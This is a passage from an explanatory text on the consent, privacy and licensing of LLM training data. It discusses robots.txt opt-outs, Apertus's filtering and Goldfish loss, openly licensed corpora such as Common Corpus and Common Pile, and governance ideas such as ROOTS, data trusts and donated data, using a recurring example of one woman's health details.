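| All three corpora | About 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

These figures overstate how much text was closed to any particular crawler, since a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only one. Among the largest sites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, while those that blocked Common Crawl held 13.3%. Some operators may have preferred Common Crawl because it is a nonprofit, and others may not have known that AI developers get data from it. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) later found a smaller difference, with 43 domains blocking GPTBot and 37 blocking Common Crawl, but it counted sites rather than the amount of text on them.

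Terms of service were much stricter than robots.txt files. Between 45% and 55% of the text in the three corpora came from sites whose terms restricted the use of their data in some way. A crawler doesn't read these terms, so a corpus can comply with every robots.txt file and still include a lot of text from sites whose terms forbid its use.

Longpre and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a site without restrictions has consented. This matters for Dolma because Common Crawl made most of the copies in it between 2020 and early 2023, before the sharp rise in restrictions. A site operator who had never heard of AI training in 2021 had no reason to block it.

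The restrictions came mainly from news sites, forums and social media. News publishers have a commercial interest in restricting access because they want to sell or protect their articles. Volunteers who run a small patients' forum may never edit their robots.txt file, although their pages are far more sensitive. The list of sites that block crawlers is therefore a poor guide to where people most need privacy.

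### New rules for old pages

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but a later change to the file doesn't affect the copies it already has. This is why the Apertus team also removed blocked sites from its older crawls. *Apertus* describes how it chose the sites to check:

1. The team ranked websites by how much text they contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb2, two large web corpora.
2. It selected the top million English-language sites and the top million sites in other languages.
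3. It fetched the robots.txt files of those still online in January 2025 and looked for rules against AI crawlers.

Removing the blocked pages reduced the English tokens by about 8% and the tokens in other languages by 4%. If a site had no file or had gone offline, the team treated its text as usable.

The procedure also leaves out small sites. Dolma's web pages come from about 45 million domains, so checking the top million would miss the great majority of domains, though that million probably holds most of the text. A small-town newspaper and Dana's blog could easily go unchecked.

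In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how excluding sites that had opted out affects a model's performance. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, with and without those sites.

| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5% |
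| Without sites that had opted out (8% fewer tokens) | 42.8% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers (a further 4%) | 42.6% |

The differences are too small to matter. The filtered model was weaker on facts from tables and lists, and at recognising statements altered to mislead it. Other experiments found weaker performance in medicine, where major publishers had opted out. All three models saw the same number of tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of losing certain sites, not of having less text. A developer who already uses everything available would be more affected by an 8% loss.

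For general-purpose models, then, respecting these objections has little effect on performance. It is less clear how much it protects privacy. Filtering lowered the share of news in the corpus and raised the share of personal blogs. News reports name many people, but journalists usually follow some rules about what they print, whereas Dana had only her own judgement to guide her when she wrote about her aunt.

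Copies on other sites are a further problem. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a long passage with *The New York Times*, and afterwards 0.267% still did, a drop of only about a quarter. Fan and colleagues found that many of the remaining matches came from sites that had republished the newspaper's articles. They also think republication helps to explain why models did just as well on current affairs without the news sites. Pruitt would have less reason to welcome republication, because a repost can keep the sentence about her operation in a corpus after the original newspaper has opted out.

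### What to assume about silent sites

For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues also applied the robots.txt rules to MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Removing sites that were known to object cut the collection by about 2%. Keeping only sites that appeared in the team's existing robots.txt records would have cut it by about 96%. The difference came mostly from sites whose wishes the team had no record of, so the amount removed depended almost entirely on whether the team treated a missing record as permission.

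Some image datasets keep the address of the image host but not of the page where the picture appeared, so even the 2% rule could not be applied to them. Xu and colleagues record this gap and do not treat the host as the picture's owner. They also prefer text sources that keep the original addresses, because these allow later filtering.

Assuming that people consent is convenient for a curator, but assuming that they don't would not give Pruitt a say either. The table shows who would decide about the three texts that mention her health.

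| Text | Who controls the robots.txt file | Whose information it contains |
|---|---|---|
| The fire story | The newspaper or its website company | Pruitt, her neighbour and the mayor |
| The blog post | Usually the blogging service | Dana and Pruitt |
| The forum post | The forum's operator | Pruitt and her brother |

Patients who post on a forum may want the same thing as its operator. An operator who wants them to speak freely can protect all of them by adding two lines to the site's robots.txt file, including those who have never heard of a training corpus and so would not submit a removal form. But the operator could later sell the posts to an AI company, and robots.txt gives patients no way to object.

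### Apertus's other rules

In addition to applying its website rules, the Apertus team masked email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers in web text. It did not mask them in code or mathematics, where too many harmless strings look like personal information. The team also kept only permissively licensed code. In each of nine languages, it removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

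The team also changed the training procedure, using a method called Goldfish loss. A model ordinarily learns to predict every token in a passage. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model never gets direct practice at predicting them in that passage. If it later starts to reproduce the passage word for word, it is likely to go wrong at one of these gaps. For the first Apertus models, the method left out about 0.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or 2%.

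Goldfish loss requires much less computation than differential privacy, but it offers no comparable guarantee. Like a filter that blocks exact copies, it does little to stop a model from reproducing a fact from its training data in other words.

### Text with a free licence

A curator can also avoid most of the open web by choosing sources that are free to reuse. *Common Corpus* describes the largest such collection, with about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or has an open licence. It includes government and financial documents, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, computer code, Wikipedia, and transcripts of about 2 million YouTube videos. Its makers compared it with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb and found less than 2% of the pages in both.

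This choice of sources probably protects privacy more than the licences do. The collection leaves out most blogs, patient forums and local news sites. Its historical books and newspapers are at least 80 years old, so most of the people in them are dead.

The Common Pile is a similar project in English, with about 1 trillion tokens. It overlaps more with the open web, because one of its sources is a selection of Common Crawl pages that carry a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission for others to reuse a work. Software finds these pages by looking for the licence notice, but *Common Corpus* points out that the notice may apply to only one photograph on the page.

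Even a correctly identified licence covers only copyright. If Dana put a Creative Commons licence on her blog, she would let others copy her words, but she couldn't give away her aunt's privacy. Version 4.0 of the standard attribution licence expressly excludes privacy rights. Similarly, the person who uploads a video of a town meeting to YouTube chooses its licence, and a resident who mentions her illness in the video has no say in that choice.

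Copyright law lets anyone use public-domain text without permission, but such text can still contain private information. US court opinions, for instance, have no copyright and can describe a living person's divorce, debts or injuries in detail. *Common Corpus* contains large amounts of legal and administrative text. Its PII filter covers contact details, bank numbers, IP addresses and web addresses, but not diagnoses or family disputes.

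### How models trained on licensed text perform

Pleias, the French company that leads *Common Corpus*, trained two small models on it. The table compares the larger one's scores, averaged over several languages, with those of models from other developers. Each question offers two choices, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | Pleias, 1.2 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | XGLM, 1.7 billion | OLMo, 1 billion |
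|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 79.7% | 79.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Choosing the right ending for a story | 52.6% | 59.4% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
| Choosing a likely cause or effect | 54.1% | 59.3% | 57.4% | 51.8% |

The makers call the results comparable to those of similar models. This is fair for grammar, but on the other two tests the Pleias model scored only slightly better than chance and clearly below Gemma. It beat OLMo on all three, which is less impressive because OLMo was trained mostly on English.

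The results for the Common Pile are more encouraging. Its makers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained with similar amounts of computing and without limiting the data to openly licensed text. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and developers now train models of this size on several times as much text.

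Quantity is therefore the main limit. *Common Corpus* has about a third as many tokens as Ai2 used to train its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Its makers accept that it is large enough only for small models, but they expect it to grow because much openly licensed material is hard to find online and rarely appears in web crawls. The Apertus team was able to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens only because it accepted web pages whose operators had not objected.

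### ROOTS and shared control

Developers lose control of all these corpora once someone downloads them. The BigScience project tried to plan for a different arrangement. In 2021 and 2022, more than a thousand researchers worked on the project to build BLOOM, a multilingual language model. Its corpus, ROOTS, had about 400 billion tokens, 30% of them English, according to Soldaini and colleagues.

Yacine Jernite and other members of the project set out the plan in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022). Organisations in different parts of the world would host the data and let model developers use it under agreed conditions. A separate body would coordinate them and help settle common rules. The people and institutions with rights in the text would keep those rights and know whom to contact.

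If a host in this system deleted a page about Pruitt, developers who used the data on the host's computers would immediately lose access to that page, unlike people who have downloaded Dolma. This advantage disappears if the host lets developers take copies, unless it can also make them delete those copies.

BigScience carried out only part of the plan. Users must accept the project's ethical charter before downloading many parts of ROOTS. Anyone who then misuses the data breaks that agreement, but the charter doesn't give control back to the people in the text. Much of ROOTS also came from ordinary web pages, whose authors and subjects had not given consent.

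A more recent Italian corpus shows how hard it is to share conversations while restricting access to them. *Testimole-Conversational* (Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti, 2026) contains about 560 million messages written on online discussion boards between 1996 and 2024. The second-largest forum is for women and covers topics such as pregnancy and menstruation. The researchers plan to share the data only with other researchers, case by case, under a non-commercial agreement. But they also give a Hugging Face address where the files are already available. Unless that page screens its users in the same way, the agreement will restrict only those who choose to apply.

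Rinaldi and colleagues replaced each username with a number. This hides the name but keeps each person's messages linked, with the exact time of each one. If Pruitt had posted on such a forum for ten years, a reader could combine mentions of her job, town and operation from separate messages. The researchers assume that users followed forum rules against sharing personal information, but accept that some may have disclosed sensitive details by accident.

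### Data trusts and donated data

A data trust would give people a more direct role. Its trustees would have a duty to manage the data in the members' interests, so unlike a website operator, they could not simply sell it to the highest bidder. They could allow one use and refuse another, negotiate conditions, and end an agreement if a developer broke it.

A trust for Pruitt's forum might let a university train a medical model on the posts but not publish them. Patients would not have to review every request themselves. A majority could still approve a use that Pruitt dislikes, so the trust would need to let her withdraw her posts.

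Such a trust would be hard to combine with an open corpus. Its value lies in being able to refuse permission to use its text, which it can't do once someone has downloaded that text under a licence like ODC-By. Models with separable parts, such as Ai2's FlexOlmo, suit trusts better because a trust could contribute to a shared model while keeping its text private.

People can also donate data directly. Since 2017, volunteers have recorded themselves reading sentences aloud for Common Voice, a speech collection run by the nonprofit Mozilla. They know what the recordings are for, and because they read prepared sentences, they reveal nothing about anyone else. WildChat collected a million conversations by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. This is much closer to real consent than anything in Dolma, at least for the users. But their chats can also include information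 about other people, such as a sick aunt a user wants to comfort.

The required number of donors depends on the size of the model. If each donor gave 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, replacing Dolma's 1.9 trillion words of web text would take

1,900,000,000,000 / 100,000 = 19 million donors.

Under the rule of thumb from 2022, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 140 billion tokens, or about 105 billion words. That would take about a million donors, which is difficult but conceivable for a large public campaign. The model would be weak by current standards, and its text would come from people who volunteer for such projects.

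Donations could also supplement other sources. For example, patients could donate accounts of their illnesses to help train a model that otherwise learns from books and government documents. As a modest step in this direction, Smith and colleagues suggest sharing results with the communities that provided the data and involving them in decisions about it. A curator could do this with one patients' forum, but not with 45 million websites.

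A trust or donation campaign could ask Pruitt about her forum post. It would have no reason to ask her about the story of the fire, because the newspaper holds the rights to that story and would be the one to join.
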